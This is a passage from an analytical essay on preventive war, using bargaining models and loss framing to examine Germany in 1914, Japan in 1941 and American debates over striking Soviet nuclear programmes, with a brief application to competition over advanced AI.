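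The thresholds depend on how the model treats the cost of war. In Fearon's version, states bear the cost only once, so it becomes trivial if they are very patient. With d = 0.99 and c = 1, the declining state would attack to prevent its chance of winning from slipping from 60% to 59.5%, which is hard to believe. In Powell's version, war permanently destroys a fixed share of the good, and the declining state makes the offers. If both states are very patient and war destroys 10% of the good, the declining state attacks only when the shift exceeds about 11 percentage points. If war destroys 20%, the shift must exceed 25 points. A declining state that starts with a 60% chance of winning would never attack if war destroyed more than 37.5%. Powell's version is more plausible for modern wars, which leave lasting damage.

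Both versions treat war as a lottery that ends the dispute. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that such theories fail the historian Geoffrey Blainey's standard that an explanation of why wars start should also explain why they stop. The gap matters in practice because defeated states often recover. A limited strike may bring the attacker much smaller losses than a war, but if the target can rebuild in a few years, the attacker has only postponed the shift and may face the same choice again, with an angrier rival.

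A state may also fight when power isn't shifting. Powell shows that the cost of maintaining forces large enough to deter an attack may eventually exceed the expected cost of a war that would remove the threat. That reasoning could appeal to a government tired of an arms race in which the balance never changes.

### Claims of a decisive AI advantage

Nuclear war between the United States and China would probably harm each of them far more than losing most of their disputes would. In the worked example, this means c is well above 5, so the declining state should wait, even if it expects to lose every later war and every later dispute over trade or territory.

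The result may not hold if peace under the stronger rival would be worse than merely losing the good, for example because the rival might overthrow the government or subjugate the population. Suppose that c = 8, so that attacking is worth −2. If the declining state expects only to lose the good, waiting is worth 1, so it waits. If it expects life under its rival to be worth −4 from the next period onwards, waiting is worth 1 − 0.9 × 4, or −2.6, so it attacks. It switches to attacking once it expects life under its rival to be worth less than about −3.3.

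This exception matters for claims that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage. An ordinary lead in AI, even a large one, might lower q and reduce the trailing state's influence and income, but a decisive advantage would also threaten its survival. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to a state about to develop superintelligence, and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war beforehand. The essay calls such a war pre-emptive, though by the usual definition it would be preventive.

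The argument is valid but depends on an estimate that no one can make well. Leaders would have to judge how badly a rival would treat them if it had a power that no state has ever had. They would also have to believe that the rival could gain this power and that an attack had a good chance of preventing it. A small change in the first estimate, from −3 to −4, reverses the decision in the example. Officials could easily make that change without noticing, whether they want to justify an attack or avoid one.

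The commitment problem would also be unusually hard to solve in this case. Fearon observes that a rising state may benefit from giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, because this removes the reason to attack it. European powers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries sometimes did something similar by letting rivals take territory to balance their own gains. But a state about to gain a decisive advantage could not credibly promise rivals a share of its future power unless it also gave up the means to take that share back.

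### Hidden investment

In the worked example, both sides know that power is about to shift. In practice, a rival usually becomes stronger because it chose to invest in weapons or technology, and it may hide the investment. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) built a model in which a state decides whether to invest, knowing that its adversary may attack.

If the adversary can see the investment, peace prevails because the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from starting a programme large enough to provoke one. If the adversary cannot see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its new strength as a fait accompli. The adversary knows this and may attack on suspicion alone, even if the state has no programme. Debs and Monteiro found that such mistaken attacks are more likely when preventive war is more effective. An effective threat deters most programmes,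 so a larger share of the remaining suspicions are false. The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits this pattern, since American inspectors found no active nuclear programme afterwards.

A simpler calculation than theirs, using the earlier numbers, shows how much suspicion is enough to justify an attack. Suppose a secret programme would cut the declining state's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3, and that the chance would otherwise stay at 0.6. The rival offers the whole good for the current period in either case. If c = 1, attacking is worth 5, while waiting is worth 2.8 if the programme exists and 5.5 if it does not. The declining state should therefore attack if it puts the probability of a programme above about 19%. If c = 4, the threshold is about 44%. A rational state may thus attack a rival that it believes probably has no programme, if the losses from war are small enough.

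It therefore matters which parts of an AI programme outsiders can see. Satellites can find large data centres, but they cannot reveal a better training method or what a company's unreleased models can do. If a shift in power came mostly from more chips, the rival might see it coming and could try to deter it, but it would have to rely on suspicion if the shift came mostly from secret advances in software.

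### Telling rational prevention from loss framing

The bargaining model and prospect theory can both explain why a declining state attacked. To choose between them, historians can check whether attacking was worse on average than accommodation by the leaders' own prewar estimates. If so, a state that weighs outcomes as Fearon assumes would not have attacked, but a state in a loss frame might have, as in the earlier prospect-theory example.

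A comparison of attack with accommodation should count every concession the leaders expected to make later, not just the current demand. A historian who counts only the immediate dispute may think Japan or Germany was reckless, even though its leaders believed that one concession would lead to many others. Even if attack looked better than accommodation, loss framing may still have influenced the decision, because a leader in a loss frame will also take gambles that an unbiased leader would take.

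An attack that was slightly worse on average than not attacking does not prove loss framing, because some leaders like risk. The loss-framing bias measured in experiments is also too small to explain a very poor gamble. A leader's personal stake in the outcome may explain it better.

Better evidence comes from cases in which the reference point changed but the forecast did not. In Fearon's model, the decision to attack depends on the odds now and later, the cost of war and the state's patience, but not on the position the state used to hold. Suppose a government stops wanting to attack once it accepts a smaller role, although its estimates of the rival's growth and its own chances have not changed. Neither the bargaining model nor a fixed taste for risk can explain that change. They also cannot explain why two ministers who accept the same estimates would disagree about war because only one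 of them regards the old position as rightfully their country's.

Such cases are hard to find. A new minister may bring a new reference point but may also be more patient or more averse to casualties, and either difference could change the decision without any framing effect. The most useful records are those in which officials repeatedly wrote down their forecasts, because a historian can then check whether the forecasts changed before the policy did.

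A state's response to a credible guarantee would also help show whether the commitment problem or loss framing was driving it toward war. If a rival accepted limits on its growth that it could not easily reverse, a state driven only by the commitment problem would no longer have a reason to attack, but a leader who still compared the present with a lost position might attack anyway to regain it.

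## Germany in 1914 and the growth of Russian power

For years before the First World War, German leaders discussed whether to fight before Russia became too strong, and many of their remarks survive. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. On 5 and 6 July Germany promised to support whatever Austria-Hungary decided to do about Serbia, which Russia backed. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Russia mobilised. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later.

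### The Russian programme

Germany expected to fight Russia and France at the same time. It planned to send most of its army west through Belgium, defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia. This plan could work only if Russia was slow to assemble its forces. Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the original plan, had assumed that Russia would need about six weeks to attack, according to the magazine Mental Floss.

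That assumption looked safe after Japan defeated Russia in 1905, but Russia recovered quickly, as Stevenson (2016) describes in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*. Good harvests from 1909 raised government revenue, and in 1910 the army reorganised so that it could mobilise faster. In July 1912 Russian generals promised France that they would attack Germany within 15 days of mobilising. In December 1913 the two countries agreed on a railway programme, paid for with French loans, that included 5,330 km of new strategic lines and would carry Russian divisions to the front up to 30% faster by 1917–18.

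Russia also planned a much larger army, under what became known as the Great Programme.

| | Before the programme | Planned by 1917 |
|---|---|---|
| Men conscripted each year | 450,000 | 585,000 |
| Peacetime army | 1,280,000 | 1,700,000 |
| Army corps in Europe | 27 | 33 |
| Guns per corps | 96 | 108 |

The size of Russia's army alone had not alarmed Germany before. In 1904 Russia already had about 1.1 million soldiers to Germany's 607,000, according to *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*, in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The speed of assembling armies mattered more, and Russia started well behind. Cvetkovski (2014), in *Railways (Russian Empire)*, attributes this to Russia's vast area, weak industry and inconsistent policy. Germany and Austria-Hungary had 32 rail connections to the Russian border, while Russia had 13 on its side. Cvetkovski estimates that Russia needed a month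 or more to assemble its armies, at least twice as long as its enemies. A 30% improvement would therefore save Russia about a week.

Austria-Hungary had already lost its advantage over Russia. Rauchensteiner notes in *The First World War* that its railways could bring 153 trains a day to the front while Russia's could bring 260, so its planners expected it to fall further behind from the fifteenth day of mobilisation.

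Germany could not easily respond by spending more. The naval race with Britain and then the expansion of the army had pushed its budget into deficit, and the government had needed Socialist votes to pass a one-off wealth tax to fund the 1913 army law. But its army was strong for the moment. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, told the chancellor in March 1914 that Germany had already carried out most of its 1913 expansion, while France had diluted its army with new conscripts and lacked heavy artillery. Germany had a window of opportunity in 1914 and seemed likely to face a window of vulnerability from around 1917.

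### From the war council to July 1914

On 8 December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II called in his military leaders after learning that Britain would help France against a German attack. Müller's diary entry for that day, *The "War Council" (December 1912)*, quotes Moltke as calling war inevitable and adding "the sooner, the better". Alfred von Tirpitz, the navy secretary, wanted to wait a year and a half. Moltke replied that the army's position would only get worse, because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster.

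Müller, an admiral who attended, wrote in his diary that the meeting had "almost no results". Moltke did not propose an ultimatum to Russia or France, and the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was not there. The Kaiser did ask for a press campaign to prepare the public for war with Russia. The diary is good evidence that Moltke wanted an early war, but weak evidence that anyone chose a date.

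In May 1914 Moltke told his Austrian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, that waiting would reduce their chances because Germany could not compete with Russian manpower. That spring he also told Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war while Germany could still fight one successfully. Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war* quotes both conversations. The account of the second comes from Jagow's papers, in which he also denied that Germany had wanted conquests. Jagow had an interest in blaming the generals, but Moltke's remarks to Conrad make his account believable.

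The civilians did not yet agree with Moltke. On 4 June Bethmann told the Bavarian envoy that Russia was becoming more dangerous, but he rejected a preventive strike because it "would topple several thrones" (Jarausch 2012, *The illusion of limited war*). The paper reprints a 1969 article that was among the first to use the diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's personal assistant. The Kaiser was less firm, and on 21 June he repeated Moltke's analysis to the banker Max Warburg.

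Early in July the general staff sent the foreign ministry two papers, one on Russia's railways and one on its growing power. On 7 July, the day the Russian parliament gave final approval to the Great Programme, Bethmann, at his country house, told Riezler that Germany's position would be untenable once Russia had finished its strategic railways in Poland. Riezler's diary entry for the next day describes a Russia that "grows and grows" and looms over Germany like a nightmare.

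Bethmann knew that an attack on Serbia could lead to a world war, but he feared that Germany would lose its last important ally if it held Austria-Hungary back. He thought Germany had a chance of winning if war came, and might split Russia from France and Britain if Russia backed down.

By 29 July Moltke was pressing for mobilisation against Russia, which added a pre-emptive argument to the preventive one. In 1918 Bethmann admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense". He recalled the generals telling him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but would not be able to in two years.

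### The dispute over Riezler's diary

Bethmann's own papers did not survive the Second World War, so historians rely heavily on Riezler's diary for what the chancellor thought. Karl Dietrich Erdmann published the diary in 1972, during a bitter argument over German responsibility for the war. Erdmann openly opposed Fritz Fischer, who put most of the blame on Germany, and Riezler's heirs kept other researchers away from his papers for years. Critics soon suspected that Erdmann had altered the text to suit his views, as Afflerbach (2008) recounts in *Ein Fukuyama seiner Zeit?*.

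When Bernd Sösemann compared the edition with the manuscript, he found extensive deletions that Erdmann had not mentioned. He accused Erdmann more of tidying up an awkward collection of notebooks and loose sheets than of changing their meaning. In 1997 the historian Volker Ullrich concluded that most of the doubts about the July entries had proved unfounded.

Sösemann still has reservations, writing in 1914-1918-online's *Riezler, Kurt* (2016) that the original July entries have not survived and that historians have only Riezler's later reworking, though he considers even this valuable. Afflerbach also points out that readers often cannot tell whether Riezler was reporting Bethmann's thoughts or his own.

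The Bavarian envoy reported Bethmann's fear of Russia in June, so the evidence for it does not depend on the diary. The diary matters much more as evidence of why Bethmann ran the risk in July, though Riezler's letters offer some support. On 22 August 1914, when Germany still seemed to be winning, Riezler told his fiancée that the war was "not wanted, but still calculated", and that it had come at the best possible moment.

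### How accurate the forecast was

The Russian programme was real, but Russia had carried out little of it when war broke out. It had formed one new corps, at Warsaw, and a rifle brigade for Finland. Of 26 planned cavalry regiments, 18 were not due until 1916 or 1917. Railway builders had doubled the line from Orel to Warsaw by August 1913, but Russia and France spent the rest of that year negotiating over the new strategic lines. Russia's finance minister tried to replace some of these with lines more useful for trade. War began before anyone could tell whether Russia would finish the programme on time.

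Germany was right to worry about how quickly Russia could attack. In August 1914 Russian troops entered East Prussia less than three weeks after mobilising, and they began their offensive in Austrian Galicia on day 24 of mobilisation, according to 1914-1918-online's *Warfare 1914-1918 (Russian Empire)*. But a smaller German force destroyed one of the two armies that invaded East Prussia. The invasion still helped France, because Germany moved two corps east shortly before the battle of the Marne.

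Russia's later record was also mixed. Norman Stone argued in his history of the eastern front (quoted in Shaplin 2021) that Russian commanders often used shell shortages to excuse their own blunders. By 1916 Russian factories were producing enough shells, and in January 1917 Russia had a superiority in the east that Stone considered comparable in some ways to that of the Western allies in France 18 months later. Sanborn, in *Russian Empire*, considers the Russian army dangerous until mid-1917. He attributes much of the upheaval that brought down the monarchy to mismanagement by generals and the government.

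German leaders therefore seem to have judged Russia's resources and speed fairly well but overrated its ability to use them. Stevenson concludes that Germany's military advantage really had eroded significantly by 1914, but he finds no such erosion in Prussia's advantage over France before the war of 1870.

No one can know what Russia would have become without the war. It collapsed in 1917 after fighting for nearly three years and mobilising about 15 million men. In peacetime it might have completed its railways and become as strong as Moltke feared, or it might have run short of money or faced another revolution like that of 1905. It is also unknown whether a stronger Russia would have attacked Germany or only demanded more in the Balkans.

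Germany's worse mistake was overestimating its current chances. The general staff promised a good chance of winning a continental war in 1914, but its plan failed at the Marne in September, long before most of Russia's new regiments were due to be formed. Even an accurate forecast of decline would not have made attacking a good choice if Germany was already unlikely to win.

### What German leaders wanted

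Fischer argued in 1961 that expansionist aims had guided German policy during the war, and later that Germany's leaders had been preparing for war since the meeting of December 1912. In *Weltherrschaft durch Hegemonie*, Geiss (1972) similarly reads Riezler's diary as evidence of a bid for world power through control of Europe. Riezler drafted an ambitious programme of war aims in September 1914. But a government winning a war may want things it would not have started a war to get, so the September programme is weak evidence of German aims in July.

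Copeland also thinks that German leaders deliberately brought about a major war, but he attributes this to fear of Russia's rise more than to ambition. In his account, they preferred war to a settlement and tried to make Russia look responsible. Riezler's August letter, which also praised the "staging" of the war, fits this reading. So does Lambi's finding, in *Epilogue*, that the army saw July as its opportunity for the preventive war it had advocated since 1912.

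Bethmann's conduct fits Copeland's account less well. On 6 July he removed a promise to support Austria-Hungary "in all circumstances" from a message to Vienna. Three days later he told his deputy that he expected to keep any war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia local. Gerhard Ritter and Egmont Zechlin, who opposed Fischer, took such evidence to mean that Germany was fighting defensively, to save a weakening ally. Jarausch, whose position is between the two camps, thinks Bethmann preferred a quick local war, was willing to risk a continental one and found only a world war unacceptable.

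In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark spreads responsibility more widely, describing leaders in several capitals who took risks without understanding where they would lead. The shift in power also affected Russia's decisions. In 1909 it had backed down over Bosnia because its army was too weak to fight, but in July 1914 its war and navy ministers supported a firm line. Clark's account usefully corrects histories that focus only on Berlin. However, miscalculation does not rule out a preventive motive, since a government that fears a later war more than a present one has less reason to check whether its gamble is safe.

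Jarausch's reading best fits the evidence on Bethmann, while Copeland's best fits the evidence on Moltke. Some of the German fear of Russia may have been a pretext, and Military Strategy Magazine argues that governments armed mainly to deter and coerce their rivals. But Moltke expressed the fear in private, to people he had no need to impress. Stevenson treats the arms race and the shift in the military balance as necessary for the war and important to its timing, but not sufficient to cause it.

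### Bargaining and loss framing

The commitment problem explains Moltke's reasoning well. He expected a later war on worse terms, and no Russian promise could have removed the new railways. It also explains some of Bethmann's reasoning. In July he briefly considered a deal with Russia at Austria-Hungary's expense. But in Jarausch's account, any agreement that left the Habsburg empire intact would have been an uneasy truce at best.

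Yet Bethmann also hoped to reach an understanding with the tsar after the crisis, once Russia had lost faith in its Western allies. He evidently thought a stronger Russia might keep a bargain if France and Britain no longer supported it. Russia's rise would also take about three years, and in Fearon's model a gradual shift leaves room for concessions along the way. The losses Bethmann expected from war are harder still to fit into the model. In June he had expected a preventive war to topple thrones, and in July he told Riezler that a general war would overturn all existing conditions, whoever won. A leader who expected such losses should have needed a very large shift in power to justify fighting, unless he thought a general war was unlikely.

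Loss framing could fill this gap, but only if Germany's reference point is clear. According to the editors' commentary in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, an edition of Moltke's memorandum of 29 July, many officers believed that Germany's position had weakened steadily since the beginning of the century. They seem to have compared the present with Germany's security in about 1904, when Russia was at war with Japan. Bethmann's reference point was probably an alliance with an Austria-Hungary that was still a great power. By either standard, waiting meant a loss. Bethmann called Germany's position "desperate" and the decision "a leap in the dark", which sounds like someone gambling to escape a loss.

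Bethmann's change of mind between 4 June and 6 July comes close to testing whether a leader's choice can change while his forecast stays the same. He already feared Russia in June, when he rejected a preventive strike. After the assassination, Germany seemed much closer to losing Austria-Hungary as an ally, as loss framing would require. But Germany's military odds had also improved. In a war that began over Serbia, Austria-Hungary would be fighting for itself, whereas Bethmann doubted that it would fight for German interests. A leader with no bias could have changed his mind for that reason.

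Bethmann also left no record of how likely he thought each kind of war was, so historians cannot calculate whether, by his own estimates, his gamble was worse than waiting. The bargaining explanation is enough to explain Moltke's position, and Bethmann's too if he believed that Russia would probably stay out. Members of the Kaiser's circle believed this on 5 July, according to the diary of Hans von Plessen, the Kaiser's adjutant general.

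## Japan in 1941 and the American oil embargo

Unlike Bethmann, who left no estimate of his chances, Japan's leaders left many. Before they attacked the United States on 7 December 1941, they compared forecasts of oil, warships and aircraft at a series of conferences, and several of them admitted that Japan might lose. Much of the evidence comes from postwar US Army histories that drew on the work of former Japanese officers. Tomioka used official documents and private papers for *Political Strategy Prior to Outbreak of War*, but he had headed the operations section at Imperial General Headquarters, so he had a stake in how the decision to attack was judged.

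### The move south and the embargo

According to the military historian Morton in *Japan's Decision for War*, Japan's attack on China in July 1937 grew into a full-scale war that its generals had neither expected nor wanted. Four years later, Japan still had not won. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which insisted that it withdraw completely from China.

After Germany overran the Netherlands and France in 1940, the Dutch and French colonies in South-East Asia were hard to defend. The Dutch East Indies had the oil Japan needed, but talks about buying more of it collapsed on 18 June 1941. On 2 July Japan's leaders decided at an Imperial Conference, a formal meeting in the emperor's presence, to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. In late July Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, which gave them bases within reach of Singapore,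 the Philippines and the Indies.

President Roosevelt had offered Japan equal access to Indochina's raw materials if it would leave the colony neutral. After the offer produced no agreement, he froze Japanese assets in the United States on 26 July, and Britain and the Dutch did the same. JACAR's *Data commentary*, from a Japanese historical archive, records that the United States also banned oil exports to "aggressor countries" on 1 August. The freeze mattered more than the ban, because without dollars Japan could not pay for any oil.

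According to *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, one of the postwar histories, Japanese leaders had put the chance of an economic break at fifty-fifty or less, so at least some of them had considered the possibility and gone ahead. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, from the same series, therefore seems to overstate how unexpected the embargo was when it describes it as a complete surprise in Tokyo.

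### Oil, warships and the choice of December

The first estimates of Japan's oil differed because they covered different stocks. On 29 July, the Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) estimated that Japan had about six weeks to find new heavy oil and ten weeks to find new petrol, excluding stocks the armed forces already held. Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval general staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. Teiichi Suzuki, the Planning Board's president, told the Imperial Conference of 6 September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, however strictly the government rationed civilians (Suzuki, in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*).

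By the end of October the Planning Board had a fuller forecast, which assumed that Japan would capture the southern oil fields. The navy had its own forecast of the Japanese fleet's strength relative to the American fleet's.

| If war began in December 1941 | Japanese oil stock (million tons) | Japanese fleet as a share of the American |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8.4 | 75% |
| After one year | 2.55 | no figure |
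| After two years (1943) | 0.15 | about 50% |
| After three years (1944) | 0.70 | 30% or less |

The forecasts for the second and third years imply that Japan would use about 0.4 million tons of oil a month. At that rate, its initial stock would last 21 months without new supplies, and the stock left after two years would last about 11 days. Japan therefore had to take the oil fields within four or five months of starting the war. The Planning Board expected demand to exceed supply by the middle of the war's second year if Japan waited until March 1942.

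The fleet figures, from *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, cover only ships fit for action. Japanese planners had long wanted a fleet at least 70% as strong as America's, because they thought an attacking fleet had to be about 50% larger than the defender's. Japan met that target in 1941. Nagano also estimated that 40% of the American navy was in the Atlantic, which would give Japan an advantage of about five to four in the Pacific.

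In July 1940 Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act. A 1944 US Navy report, reproduced in GG Archives' *The Wartime Navy*, describes this programme as an expansion of about 70% in combat tonnage. By the end of 1941 the United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships planned or under construction, while Japan had less than 320,000.

Japan could have waited into 1942 if shipbuilding had been its only concern. Oil shortages by themselves would have pushed it towards the Indies, but not necessarily into war with the United States. Because it faced both problems, Japan had to fight while its fleet could still protect the route south and while it had enough oil to last until the captured wells were producing.

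The season also limited when Japan could attack. The army wanted to finish its southern campaign by spring, when the weather would make a Soviet attack in Manchuria easier. Britain and the United States were also adding about 4,000 soldiers a month in Malaya and the Philippines. *Conclusions Reached After Study*, a summary of the October discussions, rates March better than December for diplomacy but too late for an offensive. The leaders settled on early December.

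### From September to December

On 6 September the Imperial Conference agreed to negotiate while preparing for war, and to decide on war if the talks showed little promise by early October. Its minimum demands were that the United States and Britain stop helping China, stop strengthening their bases in the Far East and restore trade. On 24 September the army and navy chiefs asked for a decision by 15 October.

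The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, wanted more time. When he met his senior ministers on 12 October, the war minister, Hideki Tojo, objected that a deal would mean giving way over the troops in China. The navy minister left the choice to Konoye. Two days later Konoye urged Tojo to give in temporarily to avoid war, and Tojo refused. Konoye resigned on 16 October, and the emperor made Tojo prime minister with instructions to reconsider the September decision.

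Tojo's government spent a week reviewing its options and reached much the same conclusion. On 5 November it decided to attack in early December unless negotiations succeeded by the end of November. Japan made two last offers. On 26 November the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, replied with terms that included Japanese withdrawal from China and Indochina.

At the final conference on 1 December, Yoshimichi Hara, president of the emperor's Privy Council, asked whether Hull meant "China" to include Manchuria, which Japan had occupied since the early 1930s. The foreign minister was not sure but thought he did. The leaders then approved the war without knowing for certain how much territory they would have to give up for peace.

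### Why they accepted the risk

Nagano told the September conference that Japan could neither conquer its enemy nor break the enemy's will to fight, and that even a great naval victory would not end the war (Nagano, in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*). But he expected American forces to be hard to resist by the second half of 1942, so if war was coming, he wanted to fight it before then. In November he said that nobody could tell whether Japan would still have a chance several years into the war. The new navy minister, Shigetaro Shimada, was confident about the early battles but not about a war that lasted into a third year.

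Tojo argued for war by pointing to what Japan would lose by waiting. At the end of November, Konoye, by then out of office, asked why Japan could not carry on without American trade and without a war. Tojo answered that this would lead to "gradual impoverishment". Japan planned to seize South-East Asia, fortify a ring of islands around it and make the fighting so damaging to the Americans that they would accept a settlement. Tojo did not promise victory over the United States.

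### Loss framing or a rational choice

Prospect theory predicts that leaders who must choose between gradual impoverishment and a war that might fail will gamble on the war. Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, analysed transcripts of the Japanese leaders' discussions and found results consistent with the theory. Taliaferro also uses it to explain Japanese policy in 1940 and 1941 in *Balancing Risks* (2004). On this reading, the leaders' reference point was an empire that included their gains in China, so they saw withdrawing from China as a loss even if it would restore their oil supply.

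Documents from before the attack support that choice of reference point. Non-interference in China came first among the September demands. At the meeting on 12 October, ministers accepted Tojo's condition that any agreement must leave the "fruits" of the China war untouched. On 1 December Hara said that another concession would wipe out what Japan had won from China in the war of 1894. The choice also fits Levy's point that people adjust quickly to gains, since Japan had held much of its territory in China for four years or less.

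The officials' October review even included the question of how accepting the American terms would leave Japan compared with its position before 1937. Measured from that earlier reference point, withdrawal would have been a much smaller loss. *Conclusions Reached After Study* contains no answer to the question.

Morton's account supports the opposing view, that the leaders chose rationally given what they thought they would lose by submitting. He thinks they saw only two options, submission and war, and would probably have chosen war even if they had fully understood the risks. Suzuki warned on 5 November that Japan would soon lose the strength to resist and would then have to yield to the United States. This is a commitment problem, because Roosevelt could offer oil in return for a withdrawal but could not guarantee that a stronger United States would never cut off the oil again and demand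 more.

How rational Japan's choice to fight was depends on what China was worth to it. Giving up the unwinnable war there for oil and peace would have been a good trade if China was worth little, but a disaster if Japan's security depended on it. Prospect theory offers a reason the leaders valued China so highly, but they may simply have wanted it. The army's programme of 1936 already called for a "firm position" on the Asian mainland, a year before the war in China began.

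Konoye and Tojo heard the same forecasts of oil and ships but reached opposite conclusions. They also disagreed about the odds of success, as Carter and Vance did over Iran. Konoye told his ministers he had great confidence in the talks, while Tojo saw no chance that they would succeed. Their opposite conclusions therefore may not mean that only Tojo was in a loss frame.

No one put a figure on the chance of winning either, though one would help show whether the choice was close enough for loss framing to matter. Shimada at least seems to have thought it was close, because he told his colleagues that both courses carried great risks. Loss framing could have tipped his judgement, but the bargaining explanation needs fewer assumptions about Tojo.

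Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941* offers another explanation, which Kingston summarises in *A High-Stakes Gamble*. Many leaders privately doubted the war, but the decision-making system left nobody feeling responsible for it. Radical officers had assassinated supposed traitors in the 1930s, which made senior officers afraid to look weak. Together, such leaders could approve a gamble that few of them would have chosen alone. The navy minister's refusal to commit himself on 12 October fits this account well.

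### Which estimates were right

Japanese planners' forecast of American shipbuilding was sound. *World War II naval campaigns*, a history website, lists 18 fleet carriers and eight battleships among the ships the United States added by 1945. This expansion was easy to foresee because Congress had publicly approved the programme.

The navy's forecast of American aircraft production looks suspiciously accurate. *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War* gives predicted output as 47,900 planes in 1942 and 85,000 in 1943, and American factories actually built about 47,800 and 85,900. The compilers may have mixed postwar figures into the prewar estimate. The fleet ratios come from the same history, so they also deserve some caution, but Nagano's September speech confirms that the navy expected a rapid decline.

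Japan did worse at forecasting its own losses. It expected new ships to replace most of its lost merchant shipping, but by the end of the war's second year, losses exceeded construction. Japan could make little use of captured oil without tankers to bring it home.

Japan's most serious mistake was believing that the United States would settle. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who conceived the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned that taking Hawaii or even San Francisco would not be enough, and that Japan would have to dictate peace in the White House. Japan's plan for ending the war, adopted on 13 November, relied instead on events such as the collapse of Britain or the end of Germany's war with the Soviet Union. Germany announced a halt to its eastern operations on 7 December, the day of the attack. The attack also united the American public behind the war, which made a compromise much less likely.

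Morton thinks Japan's biggest error may have been to attack American territory at all. The October review had concluded that Japan could not fight Britain and the Netherlands without the United States joining in. Japan's leaders therefore treated American entry as certain, when it was no more than likely. In February only 39% of Americans would risk war to keep Japan out of the Indies and Singapore, but by September 70% wanted to check Japanese expansion even at that risk.

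### What American officials expected

The State Department saw new economic restrictions as a warning to Japan. Roosevelt wanted to keep the Pacific quiet because he needed his ships in the Atlantic. Many historians think he meant to keep licensing some oil sales after he froze Japan's funds, and that the officials who controlled those funds turned his order into a complete cut-off. Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, had advised against the freeze, and when it came he told his commander in Asia to take precautions.

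Before the embargo, Japan's decline had been fairly gradual, with its relative naval strength expected to fall over two or three years. The embargo added a much shorter deadline, because every month of talks used up oil that Japan would need if the talks failed. A measure meant to encourage negotiation therefore made negotiating riskier for Japan, and American controls on chip sales to China could create a similar danger. In Fearon's terms, the embargo concentrated more of the shift in power in a single period, which made a bargain harder to reach.

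The conflict predated the embargo. Japan had accepted the risk of war on 2 July, and Yamamoto's staff had been studying an attack on Pearl Harbor since January. But in March the navy had only a rough study of a total war against both Britain and the United States, and the army and navy did not agree on a strategy for such a war until mid-August, weeks after the freeze.

By November, American commanders were as eager to delay war as Japan's were to start it soon. Stark and General Leonard Gerow, the army's chief war planner, favoured a temporary agreement with minor concessions so that the United States could finish its defences in the Philippines. Hull doubted that Japan would accept, and China protested bitterly and Churchill supported it. Roosevelt dropped the idea on 26 November. A truce that restored some of Japan's oil supply might have eased the shorter of its two deadlines, but the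 American fleet would have kept growing.

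## Rival nuclear programmes attacked or left alone, 1945 to 2026

Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 both went to war, so they cannot show how often leaders who fear decline hold back. Nuclear programmes offer a better comparison, because since 1945 states have attacked some of them and left others alone. A first bomb can also change the balance of power between two countries abruptly, and abrupt shifts are the most dangerous kind in Fearon's model.

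### The American lead over the Soviet Union

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, and its leaders knew that the monopoly would end. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, argued in January 1946 that a truly realistic government would destroy any potential enemy's capacity to make atomic weapons. The military historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but that leaders often advocated it cryptically because it clashed with an American ideal of never striking first.

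The American nuclear monopoly had limited military value. The United States had 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. In May 1949 a committee of officers concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves defeat the Soviet Union or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. The monopoly also seemed likely to last several more years. In July 1949 American intelligence gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

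Between February and April 1950, Paul Nitze of the State Department led the team that wrote NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy. Nitze thought war had become considerably more likely since the previous autumn, according to *America's Cold Warrior*. His team forecast that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to seriously damage the United States in a surprise attack.

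The team compared four policies: continuing existing policy, withdrawing from the world, going to war, and rapidly building up American forces. It rejected war because bombing would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and the Soviet army could still seize most of Europe and Asia. It also expected many Americans to find a surprise attack repugnant. It recommended the build-up, and after the Korean War began in June 1950, American defence spending more than tripled.

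In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace. The State Department disowned the speech. The air force then suspended a general who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week. President Truman told the public that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed that worry about the shrinking nuclear lead was common among senior American officials. He argued that the changing balance and their worry about it affected how hard they pushed their rivals, even though neither led to a preventive war. In late 1950, when the build-up had barely begun, they avoided widening the Korean War. By 1953 they had a far larger arsenal and were more willing to escalate.

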